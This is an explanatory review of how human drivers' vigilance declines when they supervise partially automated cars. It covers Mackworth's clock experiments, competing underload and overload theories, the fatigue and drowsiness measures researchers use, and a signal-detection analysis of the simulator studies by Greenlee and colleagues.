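# Vigilance decrement, passive fatigue and drowsiness in drivers supervising partial automation

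## What must a driver do under partial automation, and what do vigilance, fatigue and drowsiness mean?

Under partial automation, a car steers and controls its speed at the same time while the driver supervises, watching the road and stepping in when needed. SAE International, an engineering body, classes this as Level 2 on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive itself wherever a human could). Most of these systems work on motorways, where the scenery changes slowly and little happens. Since the 1940s, psychologists have found that people who watch an uneventful process for rare problems get worse at it as the minutes pass. Researchers have applied this finding to drivers, and they also worry that supervision tires people because there is so little to do, and that it makes them drowsy.

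### The supervising driver's job

On a motorway, a Level 2 car holds a set speed, slows when the vehicle ahead slows, and follows the lane markings. The driver has nothing to do with their feet and very little to do with their hands, but must watch the traffic, the mirrors and the car's own behaviour to judge whether it is reacting to the things they can see. In a chart for the public, SAE International (2022) tells drivers that they "must constantly supervise these support features" and steer, brake or accelerate as needed to stay safe. The wording in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) is similar, with continual supervision and intervention when needed. SAE International gives the example of someone who stops monitoring the road while adaptive cruise control is on, and who still has the role of driver despite neglecting it.

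At Level 2 the human does the monitoring, so the need to intervene can arise without warning. The car may be able to signal some difficulties, such as lane markings too faint to follow. But if its sensors and software never register a stopped lorry, it gives no alarm and continues at the same speed, and the only sign of failure is that it does not brake. The essay *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* puts the time from normal driving to a fatal crash at "a handful or two of seconds", and the time a mentally absent driver may need to grasp the situation again at tens of seconds. These are rough magnitudes in an argument for driver monitoring, not measurements. But even a short delay matters, because a car at 110 km/h travels about 30 metres every second.

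Such moments are also rare. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021), a review of how researchers measure drivers' vigilance, cites an on-road analysis of one advanced system in which the driver had to intervene only once every 150 to 250 miles, or roughly every two to three and a half hours at 70 mph. At that rate, someone who drives 50 miles a day would have to intervene about once every three to five days.

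Under Level 3, or conditional automation, the system monitors the road, and the driver may look away. The driver must take over when the system requests it or after an evident malfunction. Many fatigue experiments simulated Level 3, where the takeover request gives experimenters a convenient point from which to time the driver's response. The literature does not distinguish the levels very well. McWilliams and Ward use "partially automated driving" for Levels 1, 2 and 3 together, and *Effects of a Motion Seat System on Driver's Passive Task-Related Fatigue*, which tested a moving car seat on a motorway, describes both Level 2 and Level 3 as requiring sustained monitoring, although SAE International's definition of Level 3 does not. An experiment's stated level therefore matters less than whether participants had to watch the road and whether they could count on an alarm. A participant in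 a Level 3 simulator who is told to keep watching the road is doing something close to a Level 2 driver's job, except that an alarm will signal when to take over.

### Mackworth's clock

The idea that keeping watch wears people out comes from the Second World War. British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for the small blips that indicated German submarines. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on military crew performance, these observers were extensively trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more blips as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why, in 1943 according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025).

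Mackworth built a stand-in for the radar screen, in which a six-inch pointer moved round a plain white face one small step each second. Occasionally the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the observer had to report it. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 in each half-hour. The longest watch lasted two hours. Other participants watched for one hour, or for two half-hours with a half-hour break.

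In a study Mackworth published in 1948, observers did well at first, but their accuracy had dropped by about 10 per cent after 30 minutes and fell more gradually over the rest of the two hours, according to the National Academies. Psychologists now call this pattern the vigilance decrement. Many later experiments with other displays and sounds have also found it. In most of them, the decline is complete 20 to 35 minutes into the watch, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15 minutes.

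Mackworth also tried to reverse the decline. A half-hour break restored performance completely. In another condition, observers expected a telephone message while they watched. Waiting for it worsened their performance overall, but their detections rose sharply when the message came, an hour in, with an instruction to try harder. A second display showing when an aircraft had supposedly entered a danger zone made no difference, although observers had been told to expect more signals there. In *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field, Klein and Feltmate (2025) classify both the telephone call and the rest break as salient interruptions. They add that feedback on performance also helped, but just urging people to be attentive did not. That last result is a problem for a safety scheme that relies on instructing drivers to supervise constantly.

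Missed signals are the classic sign of the decrement, but slower responses are another. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which people responded more slowly as a watch of 40 to 50 minutes went on, and sped up again after an interruption. Slower responses may be the more useful sign for driving, since a driver who brakes late for a stopped lorry has in a sense detected it.

It is hard to tell from the clock test alone how much of this applies to motorway driving. Mackworth's observers had something to report every couple of minutes, while a supervising driver may wait hours, and people detect signals less reliably when they are scarce. But a lorry is more conspicuous than a skipped step of the clock hand, and the National Academies' chapter also reports that people detect conspicuous signals better and more steadily over time. Because these two differences have opposite effects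 on detection, only experiments with drivers can show how much of the clock result applies to them.

### Three conditions that look alike

Part of the difficulty in this field is that researchers use "vigilance" in different senses. Hemmerich and colleagues point out that neurophysiologists use it for a position on the scale between sleep and high excitement, so low vigilance is nearly the same as drowsiness. Psychologists who study monitoring use the word more narrowly. Hemmerich and colleagues define vigilance as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical stimuli, and one of their examples is a long, straight highway with hardly any traffic.

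In that narrower sense, the vigilance decrement is the slope of detections or response times plotted against minutes on the task. The slope does not show why the observer's performance changed. Klein and Feltmate list several possibilities: the observer may have become less able to tell signals from harmless events, become more reluctant to report a doubtful signal, or been looking or thinking elsewhere.

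Passive fatigue is a state of the person caused by prolonged monitoring that requires little or no action. The term comes from Paula Desmond and Peter Hancock, who in 2001 distinguished it from active fatigue, which is caused by long stretches of demanding control, such as hours of steering and braking in heavy traffic. Both leave a person tired and less willing to go on, so a driver's complaint of tiredness cannot show which one is present. *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions*, a study of drivers' brain waves, distinguishes them mainly by the level of mental workload. A car that takes over the pedals and the wheel should therefore reduce active fatigue, but the motion-seat study argues that it can increase passive fatigue. Researchers disagree about what passive fatigue consists of. McWilliams and Ward describe attention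 running down during a task that barely uses it, whereas Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, link passive fatigue to low arousal, the body's general readiness to react.

Drowsiness is the urge to sleep. It builds with hours awake and lost sleep, and it rises and falls with the time of day, so a driver can be drowsy before setting off. Chong and Baldwin classify it separately, as sleep-related fatigue. A dull task makes it harder to hold off sleep. A change of activity can relieve boredom, but it does not make up for lost sleep.

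In a hypothetical 45-minute motorway drive in a Level 2 car, a slow vehicle pulls out ahead at minutes 5, 20 and 40, and each time the car fails to brake. Most of the drives in the 20 papers that McWilliams and Ward tabulate were shorter than 45 minutes.

A driver's performance can decline without fatigue or sleepiness. Suppose a driver sets off at ten in the morning after a good night's sleep. She brakes promptly at minute 5 and again at minute 20. Otherwise, the car handles dozens of other vehicles smoothly, and she comes to expect that it will handle the next one. At minute 40 she brakes a second too late, though she is wide awake and enjoying the drive.

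A second driver, equally well rested, is bored by minute 15 and by minute 35 feels listless and fed up with the road, but he is in no danger of falling asleep. When the third vehicle pulls out, he brakes as quickly as he did for the first, because it is large and close and he has forced himself to keep looking. He has passive fatigue, which an experimenter who measured only his braking would miss.

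The third driver has slept for only four hours, and her eyelids are already heavy on the slip road, before monitoring could have tired her. She responds slowly at minute 5 and equally slowly at minutes 20 and 40. She is drowsy and the most dangerous of the three, but by definition she shows no vigilance decrement, because her response times do not change during the drive.

A driver can have more than one of these conditions at once, and one can contribute to another. Distinguishing them matters because the remedies differ. Having something to do might help a bored driver, but it would be a poor substitute for sleep if the driver is drowsy.

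### What the measures record

McWilliams and Ward sort the instruments by when researchers use them. Questionnaires before and after a drive are cheap and do not disturb the driver, but they rely on memory and cannot show when anything changed during the drive. Measurements during the drive can show this, but they require sensors on the body or an extra task.

Drivers usually rate their own drowsiness on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). A rating takes a few seconds, so experimenters can ask for it repeatedly on the road, though each question slightly breaks the monotony. Cameras measure PERCLOS, the percentage of time the eyes are mostly closed, commonly defined as the eyelids covering at least 80 per cent of the pupil. Electrodes beside the eyes detect slow rolling eye movements, a smooth sideways drift that appears as a person approaches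 sleep.

The psychomotor vigilance task (PVT) is a reaction-time test lasting several minutes, in which a person presses a button each time a light appears, at random intervals of a few seconds. Slow responses, commonly those over half a second, count as lapses, which become more common with sleep loss. Although it is called a vigilance task, the PVT has little in common with Mackworth's clock, because its signals are frequent and unmistakable. Drivers can't do it properly while supervising a car, so researchers usually give it before or after the drive. A test after the drive may miss some of the decline in vigilance, because Mackworth's observers recovered after a break, and pulling over and starting a new task is already something of a break.

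In the detection response task (DRT), the driver presses a button in response to a light, sound or vibration that occurs every few seconds during the drive, and the equipment records response times and misses. Researchers also use the DRT to gauge how much attention another task takes, so slower responses may mean that the driver is less alert or busier. Alpha power, the strength of 8 to 12 Hz brain waves recorded from the scalp, is similarly ambiguous. It often rises with fatigue, but researchers can interpret the rise in other ways.

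Researchers measure workload and engagement with questionnaires. The NASA-TLX combines people's ratings of a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and of their own effort, performance and frustration, into one workload score. Drivers often give lower scores after automated driving than after manual driving, which fits the idea of underload (too little demand to keep a person engaged). But a low score means the driver found the task easy, which doesn't show that their attention slipped. The Dundee Stress State Questionnaire and its shorter version, the Short Stress State Questionnaire, cover engagement, distress and worry, with items such as "my mind is wandering very much". Researchers usually give them before and after a drive to measure the change. In one experiment that McWilliams and Ward describe, engagement fell over the drive overall, and fell further when drivers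 used the automation.

These questionnaires come closest to measuring passive fatigue. The bored driver on the imagined motorway would stand out on them, and the drowsy driver would stand out on the KSS. The cheerful driver who braked late at minute 40 would have normal scores on all of these measures.

### Why lane keeping no longer helps

For a long time, researchers could measure tired driving well from the car's position in its lane. A tired driver corrects the steering later and more coarsely, so the car weaves. This raises the standard deviation of lane position, which measures how widely the car strays around its average line. Chong and Baldwin cite a manual-driving experiment in which game-like rewards for good driving delayed the feeling of fatigue, reduced weaving and made drivers accidentally cross the lane markings less often.

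When the car steers, lane position no longer measures the driver's performance. A computer can still log it many times a second, but the trace describes the steering software and looks the same whether the driver is alert or asleep. Researchers lose a continuous record that required no extra effort from the driver, as well as the obvious measure for comparing manual and automated drives.

The substitutes are worse. The most direct one is to stage a failure and time the driver's response, and nine of the 20 papers in McWilliams and Ward's table relied on a single staged event. One event gives only one response time per driver, which cannot show a decline in that driver, so the experimenter has to compare drivers who met the failure early with others who met it late, or drivers with automation with drivers without it. Repeating the event gives more data, but drivers who have met one failure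 are more likely to expect another. The DRT restores a steady stream of responses, but it does so by giving an underloaded driver a small task every few seconds, which may relieve some of the underload the experimenter set out to study.

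## Why would having less to do make a driver less alert?

Pressing a button every few seconds can relieve a supervising driver only if supervision demands too little of her. Many psychologists think it does, and they explain the vigilance decrement by underload. Others have found that people who watch for rare events describe it as hard, unpleasant work, and they explain the same decline by overload. If they are right, the button adds to the driver's load. In the earlier example of a 45-minute motorway drive, where the car fails to brake for a slow vehicle at minute 40, both groups expect the driver to brake late. They disagree about why she has become less alert since minute 5, and therefore about what would have helped.

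### Explanations from underload

The oldest explanation is falling arousal. Mishler and Chen trace it to A. T. Welford's 1968 work in *Boring but Demanding*, a study of secondary tasks under partial automation. A quiet motorway gives the driver little to look at, and the car leaves her almost nothing to do. With so little stimulation, her arousal drops, so when a slow vehicle appears she registers it weakly and reacts late. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a possible physical basis in the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of brainstem cells that releases norepinephrine. People do badly on attention tasks when it is either underactive or overactive.

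Mackworth reported in 1950 that amphetamine, a stimulant, lessened the decrement, which fits this account. Pattyn, Neyt and colleagues (2008) found that heart rate and breathing declined along with performance, which Mishler and Chen cite as evidence of underarousal. This support is fairly weak, because heart rate does not track detections reliably from one experiment to the next, and anyone who sits still for long enough will probably show a slower pulse. Lost sleep also lowers arousal, so this explanation is the hardest of them all to distinguish from ordinary sleepiness.

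A driver can also stop attending while wide awake. In the late 1990s, Ian Robertson, Tom Manly and their colleagues proposed that repetition makes watching "mindless". Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) described the idea in order to test it in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*. According to this theory, a supervisory system keeps people focused on their current goal, but it becomes less effective when long intervals separate the events that need a decision. The driver has watched the car slow for other traffic dozens of times. Her eyes stay on the road, but she has stopped checking whether the car has detected each vehicle, so she doesn't check when the slow one pulls out.

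Robertson's group built a laboratory task to encourage this state. Participants press a key for every ordinary event and hold back for the rare signal, so pressing becomes a habit. People who describe themselves as absent-minded did worse on it, which the group took as support for its account. Grier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a conventional vigilance task, in which absent-minded people detected as many signals as everyone else but rated the task as more demanding. They seem to have compensated by trying harder, which mindless people would not do.

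According to mind-wandering theory, which Jonathan Smallwood and others developed, the driver's attention drifts to unrelated thoughts, such as dinner, and those thoughts use some of the attention she needs for the road. People do this more during easy tasks because a lapse in attention usually does no harm. McWilliams and Ward cite an experiment in which drivers reported more mind-wandering after automated driving than after manual driving. But a driver who was already less engaged for some other reason would also have more time to daydream, so the result doesn't show whether the mind-wandering or the disengagement came first.

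### Does capacity shrink when demand falls?

In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton (2002) proposed that a person's maximum attentional capacity shrinks when a task demands little, an idea they call malleable attentional resources theory. Most theories of attention assume that this maximum is fixed, at least over the course of a drive.

Suppose a driver's full capacity is 100 units, and driving manually takes 60, supervising takes 20, and responding to a car that has failed to brake takes 80. If capacity is fixed, the supervising driver can respond. If her capacity has shrunk to 40 because supervising demands so little, she can't, even though she could have handled the same emergency on a busier drive. Young and Stanton think this failure to meet a sudden rise in demand is probably the theory's most important prediction. In *Task pre-loading*, Young and Birrell consider a remedy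 that follows from this prediction, an adaptive system that gives the operator tasks in advance.

The evidence Young and Stanton offer is a measure they call the attention ratio:

attention ratio = correct responses on a secondary task ÷ total time spent looking at that task

A driver who gets 30 answers right in 60 seconds of glances at the secondary task scores 0.5 per second. In an earlier experiment, this ratio was lower when mental workload was lower, as the theory requires. But a driver with time to spare may look at the task for longer than she needs to, which would lower the ratio without any change in her capacity.

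If the theory is right, it also undermines the common practice of judging spare capacity from performance on a secondary task. That method works only if total capacity stays constant.

Time on task plays little part in the theory. Young and Stanton write that capacity may change in the relatively short term, but they don't say how many minutes this takes. If it takes two, the driver should be about as vulnerable at minute 5 as at minute 40. That would be a danger of automation, but not a vigilance decrement, which is a decline in performance with time on task.

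### The explanation from overload

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008), in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, argue that watching is demanding. On their account, the driver has to keep judging whether each vehicle is about to become a problem and whether the car is dealing with it. Each judgement draws on a limited supply of attention that can't refill while the driver keeps watching, so by minute 40 less is left for a vehicle that does become a problem. Helton and Russell (2015) specify that the resources that run out are those for executive processing, the mental work of controlling and coordinating other processes, and not a general reserve of willpower. They also expect tasks that burden memory to be more likely to produce a decrement.

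Grier and colleagues tested this view against the mindlessness theory. Sixty-four students acted as factory inspectors for 50 minutes. Images of parts, each made of three dots, flashed on a screen 20 times a minute, and one image in 20 had an outer dot in the wrong place. Half of the students pressed a key for the faulty parts. The others pressed it for every good part and held back for the faulty ones, as in the task from Robertson's group. If routine pressing makes people mindless, the students who pressed for good parts should have found the work less demanding.

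The two groups rated their workload almost identically, towards the upper end of the NASA-TLX. Both ended up more distressed and less engaged than the questionnaire's reference sample, and their thoughts about how well they were doing had become more intrusive. Detections fell in both groups, but less steeply in the group that pressed for good parts. This group also raised far more false alarms, averaging 15.8 per cent against 3.0 per cent in the other group.

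These results are strong evidence against the idea that watchers stop caring, but weaker evidence that they run out of any mental resource. Only 16 people in each condition filled in each questionnaire, and the low-workload comparison was four minutes of card sorting, so it differed from the long watch in duration as well as type of task. People might also have rated the watch as exhausting because they had spent 50 minutes repeatedly bringing their attention back to it.

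Measurements of blood flow in the brain provide further evidence. *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance* (Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman, 2009) describes an experiment in which people judged the length of lines for half an hour while an ultrasound probe at the temple tracked the speed of blood in a main artery. Blood flow slowed as people detected fewer targets. It was faster overall in people who had to compare the lines with a remembered standard than in people who could compare two lines on the screen. In a third group, who looked at the same display without a task, it stayed level. This is hard for arousal theory to explain, because the third group had the least to do. But the slowing in the other groups could mean either that their attention was depleted or that they gradually stopped trying, since the brain would need less blood in both cases.

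It is uncertain how far this applies to driving. Mishler and Chen observe that licensed drivers already know what a hazard looks like, so they have less to hold in memory than many laboratory observers do. Drivers often rate the workload of automated driving as low, which seems to contradict Warm and colleagues, but supervising could be less work than steering through traffic and still be tiring to keep up.

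### Constant resources, weakening control

Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015), in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention*, concluded that neither depletion nor mind-wandering alone could explain the findings, and built a theory that combines elements of both. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, a 2023 review, divides this theory into six tenets. Attention is finite, and both the task and stray thoughts use it. The mind drifts towards stray thoughts by default, so a person needs executive control to keep attention on the task, and that control weakens over time. The sixth is that mind-wandering does no harm as long as the task leaves enough attention unused.

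Suppose again that the driver has 100 units of attention, and that she needs 60 to notice in time that the car isn't braking. At minute 5 she gives 80 to the road and 20 to her own thoughts. By minute 40 her control over her attention has weakened and the split is 50 to 50, so she brakes late, although her total is still 100. If the hazard were obvious enough to need only 40 units, she would still brake on time, and her response would not show that her attention had shifted.

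Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022), in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, tested the central claim by reanalysing data from 617 people who had worked for 33 minutes at a task combining several measures. The test of executive control required participants to report which way an arrow pointed while ignoring the arrows on either side of it. Arrows pointing the other way slowed participants more as the session went on, so executive control weakened. Participants also missed more of the rare arrows that were displaced up or down from their usual position.

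The two declines were only weakly correlated (−0.14), with one accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in the other. People whose control did not weaken still missed more signals over time. Luna and colleagues warn that their measure of each person's change in control was unreliable, which would hide some of a real link, and they did not measure mind-wandering. But the theory makes weakening control the main cause of the decrement, and these data, taken at face value, suggest that the main cause is something else.

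The theory is also vague about why control should weaken if no resource is being depleted. Hemmerich and colleagues suggest that opportunity-cost models may explain this. In these models, people unconsciously weigh what they gain by continuing against what else they could do with the same attention. After forty minutes in which the car has needed no help, watching it would seem a poor use of attention. Motivation seems to matter. Luna and colleagues cite one experiment in which an unexpected cash reward after an hour partly reversed the decrement, and another in which the prospect of losing a large sum reduced it.

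### The inverted U

If both too little and too much demand are bad, a level in between should be best. Psychologists draw this relationship as an inverted U and usually credit it to Robert Yerkes and John Dodson (1908). McWilliams and Ward plot performance against cognitive load. Performance is low at both ends of the curve, with passive fatigue on the left, where load is low, and active fatigue on the right, where load is high. Partial automation reduces the load, which moves the driver to the left.

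More than one theory predicts this inverted U. Young and Stanton describe an older proposal in which rising arousal increases attentional resources but reduces working memory capacity, so people perform best at moderate arousal. Their own theory explains the curve by workload. If capacity were fixed, performance would stay level as demand rose, then drop once demand exceeded capacity. If capacity is smaller at low demand, performance is poor there too. Finding an inverted U in an experiment therefore doesn't show which explanation is correct.

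A bigger problem is that the curve can explain nearly any result after the fact unless researchers measure demand independently. Suppose an experimenter asks supervising drivers quiz questions. If the drivers detect more hazards, the experimenter can say that they were underloaded and the questions raised demand toward the peak of the curve. If they detect fewer, the experimenter can say that the questions pushed demand past the peak. If detection doesn't change, the experimenter can say that the questions moved the drivers from one side of the peak to a point of equal performance on the other.

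An experimenter can test the curve by setting at least three levels of demand in advance, for example by varying how many passing vehicles the driver has to judge each minute, and predicting that drivers will perform best at the middle level. Hemmerich and colleagues report that one laboratory study found this pattern, with a marked decrement under low and high load and none in between, but that the effect has not always replicated. They also note that people differ in what they experience as high or low load, so averaging over many drivers could flatten a real curve.

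### What each theory predicts

Every one of these theories predicts that supervising drivers will miss hazards or respond late, so a fall in hits can't decide between them. False alarms help more. Suppose that a driver first reports 90 per cent of hazards and wrongly reports 5 per cent of harmless events, and that her hits later fall to 75 per cent. If her false alarms have also fallen, to 1.2 per cent, she can tell the two apart as well as before but wants more evidence before she responds. Psychologists call this a stricter response criterion. If her false alarms have risen to 15 per cent, her criterion is the same but her sensitivity has dropped. The standard measure of sensitivity is

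d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a distance along the normal curve. In this example d′ starts at 2.9. It stays there in the first case and falls to 1.7 in the second.

Depletion theory implies a loss of sensitivity. Hemmerich and colleagues describe one study that found this loss, along with a stricter criterion and more lapses of attention, but later studies using the same method confirmed only the stricter criterion and the lapses. A loss of sensitivity is hard to check in drivers because they seldom brake when there is no hazard, and d′ measures sensitivity poorly when false alarms are close to zero.

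| Theory | Hits | False alarms | Workload and distress | More demanding monitoring | Added secondary task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling arousal | Fall over time | No clear prediction | Low workload; boredom more than distress* | Smaller decline | Smaller decline |
| Mindlessness | Fall over time | No clear prediction | Low workload, few thoughts about the task | Smaller decline if it breaks the routine* | Smaller decline |
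| Mind-wandering | Fall as stray thoughts increase | No clear prediction | Low workload*; distress unspecified | Smaller decline | Smaller decline if it displaces stray thoughts |
| Malleable resources | Low once capacity has shrunk, especially after a sudden failure | No clear prediction | Low workload; distress unspecified | Better, until demand exceeds full capacity | Better, until demand exceeds full capacity* |
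| Resource depletion | Fall over time | Steady or rising, as sensitivity drops* | High workload, rising distress | Larger decline | Larger decline, or no benefit |
| Resource control | Fall as control weakens | No clear prediction | Unspecified | Larger decline, because less attention is left over* | Depends on whether it displaces stray thoughts or attention to the road* |

*An inference from the theory's logic, not a prediction its proponents are known to have published.

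### Which theories can an experiment separate?

Making the monitoring task harder can test the depletion theory against the arousal, mindlessness and mind-wandering theories, because depletion predicts that detection will get worse and the other three predict that it will improve. Greenlee and colleagues did this in simulated partial automation, and Mishler and Chen report that detection was worse when the demands were higher. This result doesn't separate depletion from resource control, since a harder task also leaves less spare attention for mind-wandering to use without harming detection.

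Incentives are a better way to distinguish depletion from resource control. If a driver's resources have run out, a reward at minute 40 should not bring them back, whereas a driver who has let her attention drift could return it to the road. The cash reward that partly reversed the decrement therefore supports resource control, as does the telephone message that improved the performance of Mackworth's observers. Defenders of depletion can point to a proposal, described by Hemmerich and colleagues, that brain cells keep a reserve of glycogen, a stored form of sugar, and draw on it only when the task seems worth the effort. If such a reserve exists, a short recovery fits either theory, and the experimenter would have to check whether it lasts.

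Depletion theory and malleable-resources theory make opposite predictions about how a driver's workload before an emergency affects the response. Suppose one group supervises the automation on an empty road and another does so in moderately busy traffic for the same length of time, and then both face the same sudden failure. Depletion theory predicts that the busy group will respond more slowly because it has used up more of its resources, while malleable-resources theory predicts that the group on the empty road will be slower.

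Malleable resources are harder to separate from falling arousal, because an empty road lowers both demand and stimulation. Caffeine might separate them, because it raises arousal without giving the driver more to do. It should restore her performance if low arousal is the cause, and do much less if her capacity depends on workload.

Mishler and Chen designed their experiment to test underload against overload by adding a secondary task, but the result of such a test depends a good deal on the task. They point out that in earlier studies the helpful secondary tasks were mostly brief and occasional, while the harmful ones tended to be continuous, load memory and overlap with the monitoring task. An occasional question may keep a bored driver engaged, but it may also give a depleted driver a short rest from monitoring, so an improvement would not rule out depletion.

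An experimenter can't tell mindlessness from mind-wandering by brake times, because a driver staring blankly at the road and a driver planning her weekend may brake equally late for the same vehicle. The experimenter has to interrupt the drive instead and ask what the driver was thinking about.

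## Do drivers miss more hazards the longer they monitor?

The most direct evidence comes from a driving-simulator study by Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton, in which drivers supervising automation missed more hazards as the drive went on. It is less clear why they missed more, or how much of this decline in detection would carry over to a motorway, where hazards are far rarer and usually much easier to see.

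### Forty minutes of parked cars

*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants sat in a simulated car that drove itself for 40 minutes. They were 22 young adults, according to a Human Factors and Ergonomics Society summary, *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* They watched vehicles stopped at intersections and pressed a steering-wheel button when one had stopped in an unsafe position, a hazard the automation could not detect. McWilliams and Ward count 15 of these hazards per drive, or about one every two minutes and 40 seconds. By the end, participants were detecting 30 per cent fewer hazards than at the start and responding more slowly to the ones they detected. Afterwards they rated the monitoring as demanding and stressful.

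In an experiment published in 2019, 60 licensed drivers, aged about 20 on average, did monitoring tasks of varying difficulty. The car held 60 mph on a straight rural road in fog. Each waiting vehicle came into view about 175 feet, or two seconds, ahead and vanished after a third of a second. Most had stopped safely, but about one in 19 stuck out 38 centimetres into the driver's lane, and drivers had to report these. Half of the drivers passed a vehicle every four seconds and the other half every two seconds, so they met a dangerous one every 75 or 37 seconds on average, respectively. Within each group, half of the drivers knew that the vehicles would alternate between left and right, while for the rest the side was random.

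Detection fell during the drive, mostly between the first ten minutes and the second, and the team found no significant change after that. Rice University, which DeLucia had joined by then, puts the drop at between 7 and 21 per cent. It gives the best success rate in the first ten minutes as close to 88 per cent, which means that even fresh drivers missed at least about one dangerous vehicle in eight.

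Drivers detected more of the dangerous vehicles when they had fewer vehicles to judge or knew which side to look at. The team took this as support for overload. But depletion theory also predicts a steeper decline when monitoring is harder, and the team could not show that. The averages followed the predicted pattern, with the largest drop among drivers who saw frequent vehicles on unpredictable sides, but 15 drivers in each condition could easily have been too few to detect a real difference. Workload ratings were about the same in every condition. The team suggests, reasonably, that drivers may not notice when monitoring has become too hard.

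Neither experiment included manual driving, so the parked-car task itself might have caused the decline, with or without automation. *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) describes a 2022 experiment by Greenlee and colleagues in which participants looked for unsafely stopped vehicles while driving either manually or with partial automation. Their performance did not change over time when they drove manually. With the automation on, they pressed the button for more of the safely stopped vehicles and became worse at telling the dangerous ones apart. The paper also reports that Biondi and colleagues later found a similar pattern with the detection response task.

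Manual drivers' flat trend makes it unlikely that the decline comes simply from looking for badly parked cars for a long time. It is also hard to reconcile with the overload explanation. Drivers who steer and look for hazards have more to do than drivers who only look, so if the work depletes them, they should decline at least as fast. The flat trend doesn't mean that manual drivers found more hazards overall, since steering takes attention too.

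False alarms held steady in the 2018 experiment, fell in the 2019 experiment and rose under automation in the 2022 experiment. This inconsistency matters because false alarms are the main evidence for why drivers miss hazards.

### Failing to see a hazard, or hesitating to report it

d′ and the response criterion come from signal detection theory, which treats each judgement as a reading on a scale of evidence. Every waiting vehicle gives the driver some impression of sticking out into the lane. Dangerous vehicles tend to give a stronger impression than safe ones, but fog and a very short glimpse blur the difference, so some safe vehicles look worse than some dangerous ones. The driver presses the button when the impression exceeds her criterion.

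Suppose a driver reports 95 per cent of the dangerous vehicles in her first ten minutes, and 5 per cent of the safe ones. Put the average safe vehicle at 0 on the scale, and let one unit be the standard deviation of the blur. For only 5 per cent of safe vehicles to pass the criterion, it must lie at 1.645. For 95 per cent of dangerous vehicles to pass it, their average must lie another 1.645 units higher, at about 3.3. That distance is d′:

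d′ = z(0.95) − z(0.05) = 1.645 + 1.645 ≈ 3.3

By the last ten minutes she reports only 80 per cent of the dangerous vehicles. If she still reports 5 per cent of the safe ones, her criterion is where it was, and the average dangerous vehicle has slid down towards it:

d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.05) = 0.84 + 1.645 ≈ 2.5

If her false alarms have fallen to 0.7 per cent, the calculation comes out differently:

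d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.007) = 0.84 + 2.46 ≈ 3.3

Her criterion has risen from about 1.6 to 2.5, and she lets the doubtful vehicles pass.

A driver who misses one hazard in five may have lost sensitivity or raised her criterion, and the remedies differ. If she has lost sensitivity, she needs a rest, an easier monitoring task or a car that detects more for itself. Encouraging her to act on weaker evidence would recover some of the missed hazards, but she would also brake more often for vehicles that pose no danger. If her criterion has risen, she still has the information she needs. Feedback about missed hazards, or an occasional staged hazard to remind her that they do occur, might make her readier to act on it.

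In 2019, Greenlee's team found a stricter criterion and lower sensitivity, and the change in criterion was larger. The practice drive may have caused the stricter criterion, because 10 per cent of its vehicles were dangerous, compared with 5.3 per cent in the main drive. Klein and Feltmate describe an old explanation of this kind, in which observers at first overestimate how common signals are, then respond less as they learn the true rate. Greenlee's team accepted this possibility but argued that the practice drive could not explain the loss of sensitivity.

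That argument depends on how they measured sensitivity. They used A′, an alternative to d′ that doesn't assume bell-shaped distributions:

A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) ÷ [4H(1 − F)]

H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. Klein and Feltmate report simulations in which A′ fell as the criterion moved away from neutral, although true sensitivity stayed the same. The same thing happens to the imaginary driver:

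| Stage of the drive | Hits | False alarms | d′ | A′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten minutes | 95% | 5% | 3.3 | 0.974 |
| Last ten minutes, lower sensitivity | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 0.932 |
| Last ten minutes, stricter criterion | 80% | 0.7% | 3.3 | 0.947 |
| Last ten minutes, not attending 16% of the time | 80% | 4.2% | 2.6 | 0.935 |

The stricter criterion alone lowers A′ by 0.027, nearly two thirds of the drop that a real loss of sensitivity produces. So the practice drive could have lowered the measured sensitivity by making drivers' criterion stricter.

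In the last row of the table, the driver sees as well as before and her criterion is the same, but her mind or eyes are elsewhere for 16 per cent of the time. During those lapses she detects nothing and raises no false alarms, so the result looks almost the same as a loss of sensitivity, even when measured with d′. Klein and Feltmate describe a reanalysis of a large laboratory data set that found evidence of such lapses in place of an apparent fall in sensitivity. A driver like this needs something to bring her attention back to the road, rather than an easier task or a lower criterion.

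Telling a stricter criterion from a loss of sensitivity takes more false alarms than most drivers produce. In the slower condition of the 2019 study, each driver met 142 safe vehicles and 8 dangerous ones every ten minutes, so a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent means about seven mistaken button presses in that time, and a rate of 0.7 per cent means one. Some drivers made no false alarms in some periods. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that a false-alarm rate that starts near zero cannot fall much further, so a stricter criterion looks just like a loss of sensitivity.

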